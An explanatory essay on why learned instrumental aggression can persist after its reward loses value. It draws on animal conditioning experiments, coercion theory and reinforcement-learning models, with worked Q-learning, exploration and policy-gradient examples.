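# When learned aggression becomes a habit: cached value, outcome devaluation and reinforcement learning

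## Aggression as a means, and two ways of learning what to do

Instrumental aggression is an attack or threat that an animal or person makes because it brings something else, such as food, territory or money. Psychologists usually contrast it with angry or frightened attacks that follow a provocation. Animals, people and artificial agents can learn it the way they learn most useful behavior, by trying it and finding that it works. Reinforcement learning, the theory of how a learner comes to choose good actions from the rewards it receives, offers an explanation of this process. In one version of that explanation, the aggression can continue after it has stopped being useful.

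An animal feeds at a patch of berries where a rival keeps turning up. The first time the animal charges, the rival runs and the animal eats in peace. After some weeks, it charges whenever the rival appears. One day it arrives with a full stomach for the first time and has no use for the berries, but it still charges when the rival appears.

The case is invented, but Dai and Lin (2025), in *Dopamine modulation of aggression*, list securing resources and defending territory among the functions of aggression. The animal might charge when it is full for several reasons. It may still expect food from charging and still have some use for food. It may expect nothing in particular, and charge because weeks of rewarded charging have given that action a high stored value. Or it may want to attack, whether or not it gets the berries.

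An observer could not tell these explanations apart by watching one charge, but they predict different behavior afterwards. If the animal is after food, it should stop once food is of no use to it, now or later. If it is acting on a stored value, it should continue for a while, then charge less and less as its charges bring nothing worth having. An animal that wants to attack has no such reason to stop, and might look for rivals even where there are no berries.

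### Kinds of aggression

Researchers define human aggression by intent. In *Human Aggression*, Anderson and Bushman (2002) define it as behaviour toward another individual with the immediate intent to cause harm, where the aggressor also believes that the behaviour will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. A dentist who hurts a patient is therefore not an aggressor. We can't check what an animal believes about its rival's wishes, so it is safer to define animal aggression by behaviour such as charges, bites, chases and threats.

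Reactive aggression is an unplanned attack in response to a perceived threat or provocation. Psychologists also call it hostile, affective or impulsive aggression, and have traditionally held that its ultimate motive is to hurt the target. Instrumental aggression serves some other goal. Anderson and Bushman clarify the difference by separating the immediate goal from the ultimate one. A robber and a man who starts a brawl both intend harm in the moment, but the robber's ultimate goal is typically to get money, while the brawler's is typically to hurt the other man.

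Appetitive aggression is aggression that an individual seeks out because attacking is itself rewarding. *Relations among appetitive aggression, post-traumatic stress and motives for demobilization*, a study of former Colombian combatants, distinguishes it from self-defence and from attacks made for "secondary rewards, such as resources or status". *Neurobiological correlates of violence perception in martial artists* uses a narrower definition that also excludes revenge, and even pleasure in hurting a provoker, because appetitive aggression requires an intrinsic motivation to act violently. People with that motivation may look for situations where they can fight. According to Golden, Jin and Shaham (2019), in *Animal Models of (or for) Aggression Reward, Addiction, and Relapse*, aggression can be highly rewarding, and individuals can keep pursuing it despite lasting harm to themselves.

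The labels vary a good deal from one author to the next, and the variation falls exactly where the berry patch needs precision. Dai and Lin divide aggression in mice into reactive and proactive, and their "proactive" covers both planned, instrumental attack and the seeking of fights for their own sake. Golden and Shaham (2017), in *Aggression Addiction and Relapse*, give the common division as appetitive or reactive, which leaves no separate place for attack as a means. *Neurobiology of Aggressive Behavior* offers a fight over food as an example of reactive aggression in animals. So the same charge at the same rival could go under any of these headings, depending on which article the reader picked up. (To complicate matters further, students of animal behaviour sometimes use "appetitive" just for the seeking that comes before a fight, as opposed to the "consummatory" fight itself.)

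Even with the terms defined, a single attack can have several motives. The rival's approach is a provocation, driving the rival off clears the patch, and winning may be pleasant in itself. All three can contribute to one charge, and Anderson and Bushman designed their definition to allow for such mixed motives. They also point out that an angry attack may have a sensible purpose, such as discouraging the provoker from trying again.

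Instrumental aggression is usually described as premeditated and reactive aggression as impulsive. *A tool for investigating the differential functions of aggressive behavior* reports an objection from the psychologist Howard, who argues that this confuses two questions. One is whether the attacker is trying to escape something bad or gain something good, and the other is whether it is acting on impulse or under control. The difference matters most for learned aggression. An animal that has charged rivals a hundred times to get berries probably does not deliberate before the next charge. The attack looks impulsive, but the animal learned it as a means of getting food. Speed and lack of planning are therefore poor evidence that an attack is reactive, and premeditation should not be part of the definition of instrumental aggression.

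The last part of the definition is that the animal attacks because attacking brings food. "Because" can mean that the animal now expects food from the attack, or that it learned to attack when attacks brought food in the past. While the animal is hungry, both are true, so we don't need to choose between them. When it is full, one can be true without the other, and explaining how requires some terms from reinforcement learning.

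### Reward, value and prediction error

Reward is the signal a learner receives after an outcome and learns from. For an artificial agent, it is a number that the designer's program computes. For an animal eating berries, it is closer to the effect of the berries than to the berries themselves, since the same mouthful has less effect on an animal that has already eaten.

Value is the learner's estimate of the total future reward that follows a state or an action. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* writes the value of taking action *a* in state *s* as *Q*(*s, a*). Many versions of the theory give distant rewards less weight than near ones. The estimate has to include later rewards because a useful action often comes before its reward. Charging at a rival, for example, takes effort and risks a bite, and the learner gets the berries only afterwards.

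This means that an action can have a high value while delivering no reward of its own. Attacking has a high value for an animal when the animal's estimate of what follows is high. It is rewarding only if the attack itself produces the reward signal, whether or not the animal gets any berries. To call aggression appetitive is to claim that it is rewarding in this sense. A high value for attacking doesn't establish that, because the animal may get nothing out of fighting except food.

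A prediction error is the difference between what the learner expected and what it got, counting both the reward just received and the value of its new situation. Suppose the animal charges, unsure of success, and the rival bolts. The animal hasn't eaten any berries yet, but having the patch to itself is better than it expected, so the error is positive. If the rival stands its ground and bites, the error is negative. The learner shifts its old estimate part of the way toward the new evidence, and the estimate settles once outcomes match expectations on average. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) write in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* that theorists connect this kind of learning with brief changes in the firing of midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger.

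### Two ways to arrive at a value

A learner can arrive at values in two ways. A model-free learner learns action values or action tendencies directly from the rewards it has experienced, with no model of what leads to what. A model-based learner learns what leads to what and chooses by working out the consequences of each action.

In the standard case, a model-free learner stores one number for each action in each situation. Daw, Niv and Dayan call this caching in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). The learner uses the cached value without recalling the outcomes it came from. At the patch, that value would amount to "when a rival is here, charging is good". A model-based learner instead stores which situation each action tends to lead to and how rewarding each situation is. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*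 compares the first to knowing that a left turn at the intersection leads to Cedar Street, and the second to knowing how desirable Cedar Street is. The animal would store that a charge usually makes the rival run, that a patch with no rival means berries, and that berries are good when it is hungry.

When choosing, the model-free learner looks up the value it has stored for each action and favours the action with the highest. The model-based learner calculates each value on the spot by following the action forward to its likely results, then to the results of those, and adding up the rewards along the way. Daw and colleagues describe this as a tree search, because the possible futures branch.

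Some made-up figures show how the two learners differ. Suppose a charge drives the rival off four times in five, a patch without the rival is worth 10 to a hungry animal, and the effort and risk of each charge take away 1. Charging is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Leaving the rival alone is worth 2, because the animal can still snatch some berries around it. With enough experience, both learners arrive at these values and charge.

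Now the animal arrives full, so berries are worth 0. The model-based learner recalculates. Charging is now worth 0.8 × 0 − 1 = −1 and leaving the rival alone is worth 0, so it leaves the rival alone. The model-free learner looks up the same stored values as before, 7 for charging and 2 for leaving the rival alone, and charges. Daw and colleagues describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves". The 7 is stored without any record that it came from berries, so a change in the value of berries can't alter it.

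The stored value of 7 can still change. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* notes that a model-free learner can adjust to a change once it experiences the consequences directly. If the animal keeps charging on a full stomach, the charges bring negative consequences and almost no reward, so the prediction errors turn negative and the stored value falls. Model-free learning therefore predicts that the charging will persist only for a while, and how long depends on how fast the learner updates.

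The lag also occurs only if being full at the patch is new to the animal. A model-free learner can treat "rival here, hungry" and "rival here, full" as two situations and store a separate value for each. An animal that had often met the rival when full could therefore have learned, without a model, that charging is not worth the effort in that state.

Looking ahead through a long tree search takes memory and time, and mistakes can build up with every step. Model-free learning just looks up a number, which is quick, and speed matters when a rival is approaching. But a model-based learner gets more out of limited experience, because one new fact about the berries changes its estimates for every action that leads to them. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain has both systems and, where they disagree, uses the one whose estimate of the value in question is less uncertain. This is a theory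 of how such a brain ought to work, and it allows the same animal to plan its early charges and look up the later ones.

### Habit and goal-directed action

Psychologists make a similar distinction between goal-directed actions and habits. A goal-directed action depends on the current worth of its outcome and on the belief that the action produces it. A habit is an action that a situation triggers and that does not depend, at the moment of choice, on the current worth of its outcome. Gillan and colleagues give the example of driving. A learner plans each manoeuvre, while a practised driver changes gear without thinking, which works until the driver goes abroad and has to keep to the other side of the road.

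These definitions concern what an action depends on. An experimenter can test this by making the outcome worthless after training and seeing whether the action declines before the animal has a chance to relearn. However, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that when an outcome keeps some value, researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. For example, the animal at the patch may be full today but still want the berries there tomorrow, in which case a planner would charge too.

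Habits resemble model-free control in that neither a habit nor a cached value depends on the outcome's current worth, whereas goal-directed action and tree search both do. Many authors treat "habit" and "model-free" as the same thing, but Gillan and colleagues remarked in 2015 that the case for the match had so far been largely theoretical, and the older idea of a habit doesn't involve values. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) compares the two views. Classically, a habit links a stimulus to a response, so that the sight of a rival triggers the charge, whereas on the model-free view it links an action to a value, and the animal charges because charging has the higher cached value.

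Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, go furthest in separating habits from reward-based learning. They suggest that habits form by repetition alone, whether or not the action is rewarded. Every charge an animal makes would then strengthen the habit, including the charges it planned, so deliberate aggression can become habitual simply by happening often enough. Model-free learning would be reclassified as goal-directed, alongside model-based learning, because both choose actions by expected reward. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* also objects to equating model-free learning with habit, because reward drives model-free learning throughout, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of outcomes.

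The two accounts make opposite predictions about an unrewarded charge. If the animal acts on a cached value, a charge that brings nothing worth having lowers that value and makes the next charge less likely. If it acts on a habit of pure repetition, the same charge slightly strengthens the habit. The animal may still stop, because in the model of Miller and colleagues a goal-directed system shares control and can come to outweigh the habit. The accounts also differ over whether the animal values attacking at all. A cached value is a stored estimate that attacking is good, however out of date, whereas a habit of pure repetition is a well-practised response to a rival that involves no such estimate.

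## Attacks trained with food, water or a rival's surrender

Most dogs will defend a bone without being taught, so a fight over food is poor evidence that an animal has learned to fight for food. A better test is to reward an animal's attacks with something that fighting would not normally get it. Psychologists did this in the 1960s using operant conditioning, in which an experimenter rewards a chosen action and the animal comes to perform it more often.

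### Paying an animal to attack

Ulrich and Wolfe (1969), in *Research and Theory on Aggression and Violence*, describe an experiment that Ulrich and three colleagues published in 1963. The experimenters gave a thirsty rat water for attacking another rat, and the attacks increased. The increase is hard to explain as a natural defence of a resource, because beating the other rat did not uncover any water and the experimenters could just as easily have supplied it for pressing a lever.

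In a later experiment, rewarding rats with electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain was enough to keep them attacking other rats, cats and monkeys. The attacks on cats are a fairly striking demonstration of the reward's effect, because a rat has little to gain from attacking a cat and much to lose. Ulrich and Wolfe also mention a study, still under way in 1969, in which people repeatedly shocked a small animal when doing so earned them money.

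Researchers did similar work on pigeons. Sakuma and Moriyama (*The interrelation between pigeons' schedule-induced aggressive behavior and the recipients' counter-behavior*, 2019) name Reynolds, Catania and Skinner (*Conditioned and unconditioned aggression in pigeons*, 1963) among the few who had studied how learning affects the birds' attacks. According to Sakuma and Moriyama, these researchers used consequences unrelated to the other bird's behavior, such as food or electric shock.

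Skinner, as Sakuma and Moriyama report, defined aggression by its effect on others, in the form of harm or threat. By that definition, a rat that shoves another rat because shoving earns water is attacking if the shove hurts or frightens the other rat. One could object that the first rat is only working for water and isn't really attacking. Ulrich and Wolfe also admit that observers had trouble with borderline cases, though they could easily record obvious fighting.

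An animal can learn to attack as a means to an unrelated reward. The early work is much less helpful on whether it keeps attacking after the reward stops. Ulrich and Wolfe state the general rule that unrewarded behaviour gives way to other behaviour, but they report only that their thirsty rat's attacks increased. They give no attack rates and do not follow the rat after the water stops.

### Why a slow decline is weak evidence of habit

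If the experimenters had shut off the water and counted the attacks that followed, they would have been testing for extinction, the decline of a learned action once it no longer produces its reward. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who did most to develop operant conditioning, writes in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* that when an experimenter disconnects the food tray, a pigeon's pecking usually falls back to its original rate, or even below it.

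If the rat's attacks fell slowly, that would not by itself show that attacking had become a habit, because the rat may not know yet that the water has gone. This is especially likely if only some of its attacks had earned water during training. Skinner points out that few of the things we do in everyday life are rewarded every time.

Suppose, for illustration, that each attack had a one in ten chance of earning water. Even with water still available, ten attacks in a row would then go unrewarded about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The chance of an unrewarded run falls below 5% only at 29 attacks. A rat that cared only about water, and reasoned perfectly about how to get it, would therefore have good reason to keep attacking for quite a while after the water stopped. If every attack had earned water, the first failure would already have been a surprise.

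A slow decline therefore fits a planner that still expects water, a model-free learner whose stored value has not yet fallen far enough, and an animal that repeats the attack purely from habit. Their curves may differ, but to tell them apart by the curve alone, an experimenter would have to know a lot about how fast each one learns. Making the water worthless, for example by letting the rat drink its fill first, would be more informative.

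### Attacks provoked by pain

Trained attack is also easy to confuse with provoked attack. Ulrich and Wolfe report that two rats given painful electric shocks will rear up and fight each other. Researchers called this response reflexive because it came so quickly and with so little sign of learning. They found similar reactions to shock in other species, including hamsters, snakes, turtles and monkeys.

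Fights provoked by shock are not completely automatic. When pairs of rats could escape the shock, they tended to escape if that was easy and to fight if it was difficult. Learning can also change what triggers the fighting. Vernon and Ulrich started with a tone that produced no visible aggression in rats. After Pavlovian conditioning, which pairs a neutral signal with something that already provokes a response, the tone produced aggression too.

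If the rival has often bitten the animal at the berry patch, the sight of the rival may come to provoke a charge, much as the tone did. The animal would have learned to charge, but not as a way of getting berries. It would still charge when full, and an observer could easily mistake this for a habit of attacking for food.

Ulrich and Wolfe also describe a monkey, restrained in a chair, that bit a rubber hose when it received shocks. When the experimenters followed each bite with a stronger shock, the monkey stopped biting the hose, but its aggression towards other things within reach appeared to increase. Someone who measured only hose biting would have concluded that the aggression had gone. The experimenters were punishing a provoked attack rather than withholding the reward for a trained one, but an extinction test with a single target could mislead in the same way.

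### Attacks provoked by a missing reward

The more serious problem for extinction tests is that the end of a reward can itself provoke an attack. In *Extinction-induced aggression*, Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1966) trained pigeons to peck a key for food, and alternated periods when pecking produced food with periods when it did not. When the food stopped, the birds attacked another pigeon nearby, although attacking earned them no food. Some also attacked a stuffed model. The original report, as quoted in *Avian Emotions*, describes strong pecks at the throat and head, especially around the eyes, which often pulled out feathers and bruised the skin.

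Azrin and colleagues then narrowed down the cause. The birds attacked whether or not they had needed to peck for the food, and whether or not a signal told them that the food had stopped. They attacked only if they had eaten, and the sight and sound of a food delivery were not enough. Pigeons reared alone also attacked, which counts against a history of competing with other birds. The researchers found no sign of accidental reward, in which a bird happens to attack just before the food comes back and so learns to attack for food. They concluded that the change from food to no food was unpleasant and that this produced the aggression.

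In an extinction test of trained attack, an experimenter teaches a pigeon to attack for food and then stops the food. The pigeon goes on attacking, but it might well have attacked at that moment without training. Training the bird for longer would not show whether the training caused the attacks. Azrin and colleagues found that attacks lasted longer after more food rewards, and more rewarded attacks should also produce a stronger habit.

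Feeding the bird beforehand is the natural way to make food worthless, but it has a similar drawback. Prior feeding also reduced the provoked attacks in the 1966 experiment, so a decline in the trained attack wouldn't prove that the bird had been attacking for the food. A full pigeon might just not mind much when the food stops.

An experimenter could deal with much of this by adding a second group of pigeons that receive the same amount of food at the same times without having to attack for it. Both groups then lose the food. Any attacks by the second group are provoked, and if the trained birds attack more, their training is the likely reason. Timing also helps, because Azrin and colleagues found that provoked attacks were longest soon after the last food and grew shorter as time passed.

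In their own experiment, Sakuma and Moriyama put a clear plastic shield between four hungry pigeons and four well-fed targets, and counted pecks at the shield. In some phases the hungry birds got no food. In others they got food for ten pecks at a key, then the key did nothing for five minutes, and this cycle ran eight times per session. Three of the four hungry birds pecked the shield more in the phases with food. The fourth hardly pecked it in any phase, and was found at the end to have a health problem. The hungry birds were underweight throughout, so hunger alone does not explain the difference.

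After the tenth piece of food, the pigeons went to the shield and pecked it. Then they went back to try the key, and when the key produced nothing they returned to the shield, repeating this until the lights went out. It looks very much as though they still thought the key might work, and that expectation makes slow extinction hard to interpret.

Making a reward harder to earn can also have this effect. Cherek and Pickens (1970), in *Schedule-induced aggression as a function of fixed-ratio value*, changed the number of pecks that pigeons had to make for each piece of food. The birds attacked live targets when the number went up but not when it went down. The attacks peaked several days after the increase and then gradually declined to their earlier level. An experimenter who saw that pattern after reducing the reward for a trained attack could easily interpret it as a habit wearing off.

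A target can also affect how long an animal keeps up some other action. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Relationship Between Fixed Ratio Schedules*, a University of Cape Town thesis, birds earned food by pecking a key either 20 or 80 times, then went through forty minutes of extinction with a target pigeon present for part of the time. The pecking lasted longer with a target present after the 80-peck schedule, but the target made no difference after the 20-peck schedule. One possible reason is that the chance to attack had become rewarding, as Cherek, Thompson and Heistad found when pigeons on an intermittent food schedule worked a second key to get access to a target.

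The effect extends beyond pigeons. *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of what happens when an expected reward fails to arrive, lists evidence linking frustration to aggression in monkeys, mice, fish, cows and several other animals. Early observers saw monkeys and chimpanzees attack people, objects or other animals when someone withdrew an offered banana or swapped it for something worse.

But losing an expected reward does not always make animals more aggressive. In *Surprising Nonreward Reduces Aggressive Behavior in Rats*, Mustaca, Martínez and Papini switched dominant male rats from a strong sugar solution to water, while other dominant males had only water throughout. The switched rats became less aggressive. In an extinction test, then, the missing reward may add attacks that training did not produce or hide a trained tendency to attack that is still there, depending on the species or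 procedure.

### When the victim supplies the reward

In the experiments with food and water, the victim had no control over whether the attacker was rewarded. Outside the laboratory it usually has some, because it can give way or fight back. Even in the 1966 pigeon study, as Sakuma and Moriyama note, some targets counterattacked so vigorously that the attackers gave up.

In *Assertive behavior in children* (1967), Patterson, Littman and Bricker applied this idea to nursery school children. They treated the victim's reaction as the reward or punishment for the attack. A child who grabs a toy and gets it should grab again, in the same way and from the same victim. If the victim hits back, the attacker should change tactics, victim or both. A child who is peaceful at first, but is often picked on and fights back successfully, should begin to start fights.

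To test the prediction about changing victims, an observer has to follow the child rather than the pair. If a boy stops hitting a girl who hits back and starts hitting someone smaller, his attacks on her ended when they stopped being rewarded, but he is no less aggressive.

Coercion theory, which Patterson later developed, applies the same reasoning to families. A father tells his daughter to turn off a game. She shouts, he insists, she throws something, and he drops the demand. Because her outburst got rid of something unpleasant, she is more likely to do it again. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which differs from punishment because it makes an action more frequent. The father's giving in is reinforced the same way, since it ends the shouting, so each trains the other. If he usually holds out against shouting but gives in when she throws things, he also teaches her to throw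 things without shouting first.

Showing that aggressive children have parents who give in is not enough to test this theory, since some parents may give in because the child is so hard to resist. Researchers can do better by following families over time to see whether the children whose outbursts succeed most often later have more of them. A stronger test is to coach a random selection of parents to stop giving in and then compare their children with the rest. But coaching also tends to change other parental behavior, such as how much parents praise the child, so a fall in aggression would support the theory without proving that giving in had kept the aggression going.

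The theory does explain why a child's aggression might be slow to fade. Few parents give in every time, so the child's aggression is rewarded only sometimes, like that of the rat whose attacks earn water one time in ten. When the parents stop giving in altogether, the child cannot quickly tell that this refusal is different from the earlier ones. Losing the reward could also provoke an outburst by itself. Children may well differ in how strongly they react. *Expanding contingency learning models of aggression in youth* reviews experiments on such differences, including tasks that provoke young people or withhold an expected reward. For at least a few weeks, a child who reacts badly to losing a reward could look just like a child with an ingrained habit.

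Ulrich and Wolfe took the argument much further, explaining the American riots of the 1960s partly by what rioting achieved. They argued that peaceful requests had brought black communities very little, while the riot in the Watts district of Los Angeles was followed by public concern and more money for local programmes. This is a plausible account of why people might turn to violence, but they offered no test of it and conceded that such things are difficult to analyse experimentally in humans.

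A victim's surrender also complicates the question of persistence, because it tends to continue even after food or water has run out or become worthless. A child who no longer wants the toy still sees the other child back down, and according to *Translational models of adaptive and excessive fighting*, a review of animal research, winning a confrontation can itself act as a reward and strengthen later fighting. Similarly, when the animal at the berry patch is full, its rival still runs, which may reward the charge.

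## How a model-free learner stores the value of attacking

Suppose that the rival's surrender is worth nothing in itself, so that the animal gets only berries out of a charge. How long it goes on charging once it no longer needs berries then depends on how it stores what it has learned. The best-known rule for this is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, give it as:

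Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

As before, Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking action a, such as charging, in situation s, such as a patch with a rival in it. The arrow means the learner replaces the old value with the result on the right. The reward straight after the action is r, and s′ is the next situation. The operator "max" takes the highest stored value among the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much that later value counts now. The learning rate α (alpha), above 0 and at most 1, sets how far the stored value moves toward the new evidence. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error.

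### How value moves back from the berries to the charge

Suppose a charge always makes the rival run and carries no penalty, and the animal then eats berries worth 10. All stored values start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first visit, the animal happens to charge. The rival runs, but the animal hasn't yet learned that a clear patch is worth anything, so the value of charging stays at zero. Then it eats, and the value of eating rises to 5. On the second visit, charging leads to a clear patch, where the best action, eating, now has a stored value of 5, so the value of charging rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25.

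| Visit | Value of charging afterwards | Value of eating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

Eating eventually settles at 10 and charging at 9, all of which comes from eating.

This process is slow when many steps separate the action from the reward. Sutton and Barto show this with a simulated maze in which only reaching the goal brings a reward. A learner without a model learned only the last step on its first run and one more step on each further run. It needed about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route. A learner that used a model to rehearse 50 remembered moves for every real one needed about three. A model-free animal should therefore learn an attack much more easily when it comes just before a meal than when many steps separate it from the reward.

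The values fall in the same order, eating first and then charging. Suppose the berries become worthless after learning is complete. The animal charges and the rival runs, leaving the patch clear. The stored value of eating is still 10, so the value of charging stays at 9. The animal then eats and gets no reward, and the value of eating falls to 5. The value of charging falls only on the next visit, to 6.75, because charging now leads to a state with a lower stored value.

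An animal too full to eat might chase the rival off and then wander away. Under Q-learning, the value of eating would stay at 10 and the value of charging at 9, because the update uses the highest stored action value in the clear patch, whether or not the animal takes that action. Under the related rule Sarsa, which uses the value of the action the animal takes next, the value of charging would fall.

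### When the food becomes worthless

If we treat each encounter as complete in itself, the γ term drops out. We also set α to 0.1. Attacking brings 3 units of food and an injury that subtracts 1 from the reward, while sharing brings 1 unit and no injury. A well-trained learner stores 2 for attacking and 1 for sharing.

Suppose food then becomes worthless. Attacking now yields −1, from the injury, and sharing yields 0. As in the earlier example, a planner switches to sharing at once. The model-free learner attacks because its stored values are still 2 for attacking and 1 for sharing.

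Each attack moves the stored value a tenth of the way toward −1. After n attacks it is

−1 + 3(0.9)ⁿ

The −1 is the true value and the 3 is the original error, which shrinks by a tenth with each attack. The first four attacks lower the stored value from 2 to 1.7, 1.43, 1.19 and 0.97. The last value is below the 1 stored for sharing, so a greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest stored value, now shares for the first time.

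But the value of sharing is also out of date, because sharing used to bring food. One try lowers it to 0.9, and the learner goes back to attacking. It then switches between the two actions as their values fall. In all, it attacks at encounters 1 to 4, 6, 9, 12, 16, 21, 28 and 41. The last of these eleven attacks takes the value of attacking below zero. The value of sharing approaches zero but never goes below it, so the learner never attacks again.

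The attack at encounter 41 follows twelve peaceful encounters in a row. To an observer, it would look much like a relapse into an old habit, but the learner has followed the same reward-seeking rule throughout.

Gillan and colleagues tested people's choices before any relearning of this kind. Ninety people chose between pictures to earn gold and silver coins, and each choice cost them one cent. After 200 rounds, the researchers announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, which made further coins of that kind worthless. They also hid the results of all later choices, so nobody could learn from them.

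During training, each picture usually led to one place where a coin might appear and occasionally to another. Someone using a model takes into account whether a coin came by the usual route, while a purely model-free learner repeats whatever was rewarded. This difference let the researchers estimate how much each person relied on each kind of learning. People who relied more on model-based learning were better at withholding choices that could only earn worthless coins. The strength of their model-free learning made no detectable difference. A second experiment, with 95 people, had the same result.

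The people who kept paying for worthless coins seem to have done so because they lacked a model that could override their cached values, not because those values were especially strong. The evidence is only a correlation between weaker planning and persistence, and the failure to find one between stronger cached values and persistence, in a task that did not involve fighting. If aggression works similarly, an animal with a long record of successful attacks need not keep attacking once the outcome loses its value, provided it can also plan.

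### When sharing becomes the better choice

The trained learner again starts with stored values of 2 for attacking and 1 for sharing. This time, food keeps its value but becomes plentiful. Sharing now yields 3 because there is enough for both animals, while attacking still yields 2.

A greedy learner compares its stored value of 2 for attacking with its stored value of 1 for the alternative, and attacks. It receives the 2 it expected, so the prediction error is zero and the stored values stay the same. It will therefore keep attacking in later encounters.

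The learner's stored value for attacking is accurate, but its value for sharing is outdated, and it can correct that value only by sharing. The learner still values food and gets it by attacking.

Most artificial learners explore a little to avoid this. Under the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, the learner picks an action at random on a small fraction ε of encounters and takes the highest-valued action on the rest. If ε is 10% and there are two actions, half of the random picks are sharing, so the learner shares on 5% of encounters. After m tries, the stored value of sharing is 3 − 2(0.9)ᵐ, which is 1.94 after six tries and 2.04 after seven, enough to overtake attacking. Seven tries take about 140 encounters on average, though 90 or 190 would not be unusual. About 133 of the 140 are attacks, each one unit worse than sharing.

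A learner can get stuck in this way even if its environment doesn't change. Sutton and Barto ran a greedy learner on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions and noisy rewards. In about two thirds of them, it failed to find the best action because its first tries at that action had gone badly and it never tried it again. An animal that was bitten the first time it tried to share could likewise stop trying, even if most rivals would have let it eat.

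Planning doesn't necessarily help. A planner that can see that the berries are plentiful will share, but one whose model still predicts a single mouthful from sharing will attack, as the greedy learner does. Sutton and Barto compare two mazes that illustrate this. In the first, they blocked the usual short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. A learner that planned with a model ran into the barrier, wandered for a while and found the new route. In the second, they opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route open. The learner never switched to the shortcut because its model didn't contain one, and the more it planned, the less likely it was to look for one.

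Worthless food is like the barrier, because the learner gets a bad result whenever it acts on its old value and so lowers that value. Plentiful food is like the shortcut. Attacking still works as well as it did before, so the learner has no reason to try anything else.

Aggression is particularly likely to keep an animal from testing its old estimate of the value of sharing. An animal that always feeds at one bush may notice berries on the next one as it walks past, but an animal that drives off every rival never sees what the rival would have done if left alone. If the rivals learn too, they may start to flee or bite first, and sharing could then become as bad as the animal's old estimate of it.

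### Learning rate and exploration

With a learning rate of 0.5, two attacks are enough to take the value of attacking below zero after food becomes worthless. With a rate of 0.01, it takes 110. When food becomes plentiful instead, the ε-greedy learner needs two tries at sharing at the higher rate, which take about 40 encounters. At the lower rate it needs 69 tries, which take about 1,380 encounters. But the results of fights vary, and at the higher rate a single lucky or unlucky fight can change the stored value a great deal.

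Some learners instead keep a plain average of all the rewards an action has brought, so their learning rate shrinks with experience. After 100 attacks that each brought 2, such a learner needs 201 attacks at −1 before the average turns negative, and after 1,000 it needs 2,001. A learner with a fixed learning rate needs eleven in either case, because extra training doesn't change the value once it has settled. Long practice therefore makes aggression more persistent in only some model-free learners. Sutton and Barto recommend a fixed rate for a changing world because it gives recent rewards more weight.

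Exploration matters more than the learning rate when the value of sharing is outdated, because a learner that never shares will not update that value, whatever its learning rate. Q-learning has been proven to reach the right values eventually if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, which a greedy learner does not do.

Exploring has drawbacks, however. Before food became plentiful, the learner lost one unit each time it shared at random. After food becomes worthless, a learner with ε fixed at 10% keeps attacking in 5% of encounters indefinitely, even once its stored value for attacking is negative. Those attacks are random, so they aren't evidence that a cached value has survived. Designers often reduce ε as training proceeds. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) lowered it from 100% to 10% in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, where agents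 learn to attack rivals through this same update.

Random exploration also works badly when the alternative takes several steps. If eating beside a rival required three peaceful choices in a row, and the learner made each by chance 5% of the time, it would complete the sequence about once in 8,000 encounters. Sutton and Barto helped their planner find the shortcut in their maze by adding a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The bonus was proportional to the square root of the time since the last try. Starting with very high values for every action also encourages exploration, but only at the beginning, so it would not help an animal whose berries became plentiful years later.

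### Storing a tendency instead of a value

Some model-free learners choose actions without comparing stored values. A policy-gradient learner stores a preference for each action and converts the preferences into probabilities, so it takes actions with higher preferences more often. In the simplest version, it compares each reward with the running average of rewards. If the reward is above average, the learner raises its preference for the action it just took and lowers the others. If the reward is below average, it does the reverse.

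These preferences are not estimates of reward. Sutton and Barto point out that adding 1,000 to every preference would not change behaviour, whereas adding 1,000 to a stored value would make it far too high. A learner can therefore have a strong tendency to attack without storing an estimate of the reward from attacking. This is closer to the older, stimulus-response idea of a habit.

An actor-critic learner stores both the value of each situation, which its critic learns, and action tendencies, which its actor learns. The critic's prediction errors train both. When food becomes worthless, attacks at first bring less than the critic predicts, and the negative errors weaken the tendency to attack. But once the critic has learned that meeting a rival now leads to a loss of about 1, an attack that loses 1 is no worse than expected, and the error is close to zero. If the actor still strongly favours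 attacking at that point, the learner will go on attacking even though its critic correctly predicts a loss from every encounter. To stop, it has to try sharing, which brings 0, more than the critic predicts.

A policy-gradient learner therefore doesn't differ as sharply between the two worked cases as a greedy Q-learner does. With two actions, the average change in its preferences depends on how much better one action is than the other, and sharing is better by 1 in both cases. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of attacking, so it is tiny when p is close to 1. With α = 0.1 and average updates throughout, a learner that starts out attacking 99% of the time needs about 540 encounters before it shares half the time, and one that starts at 99.9% needs about 5,060.

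Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) call this problem saturation in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, and name a sudden change in the environment after learning as one of its causes. When the learner is almost certain to choose one action, it gets almost no signal to change, and random variation in its rewards hardly moves its preferences either. They propose an update that lets this variation shift the preference for the favoured action, so that the learner drifts until it tries something else.

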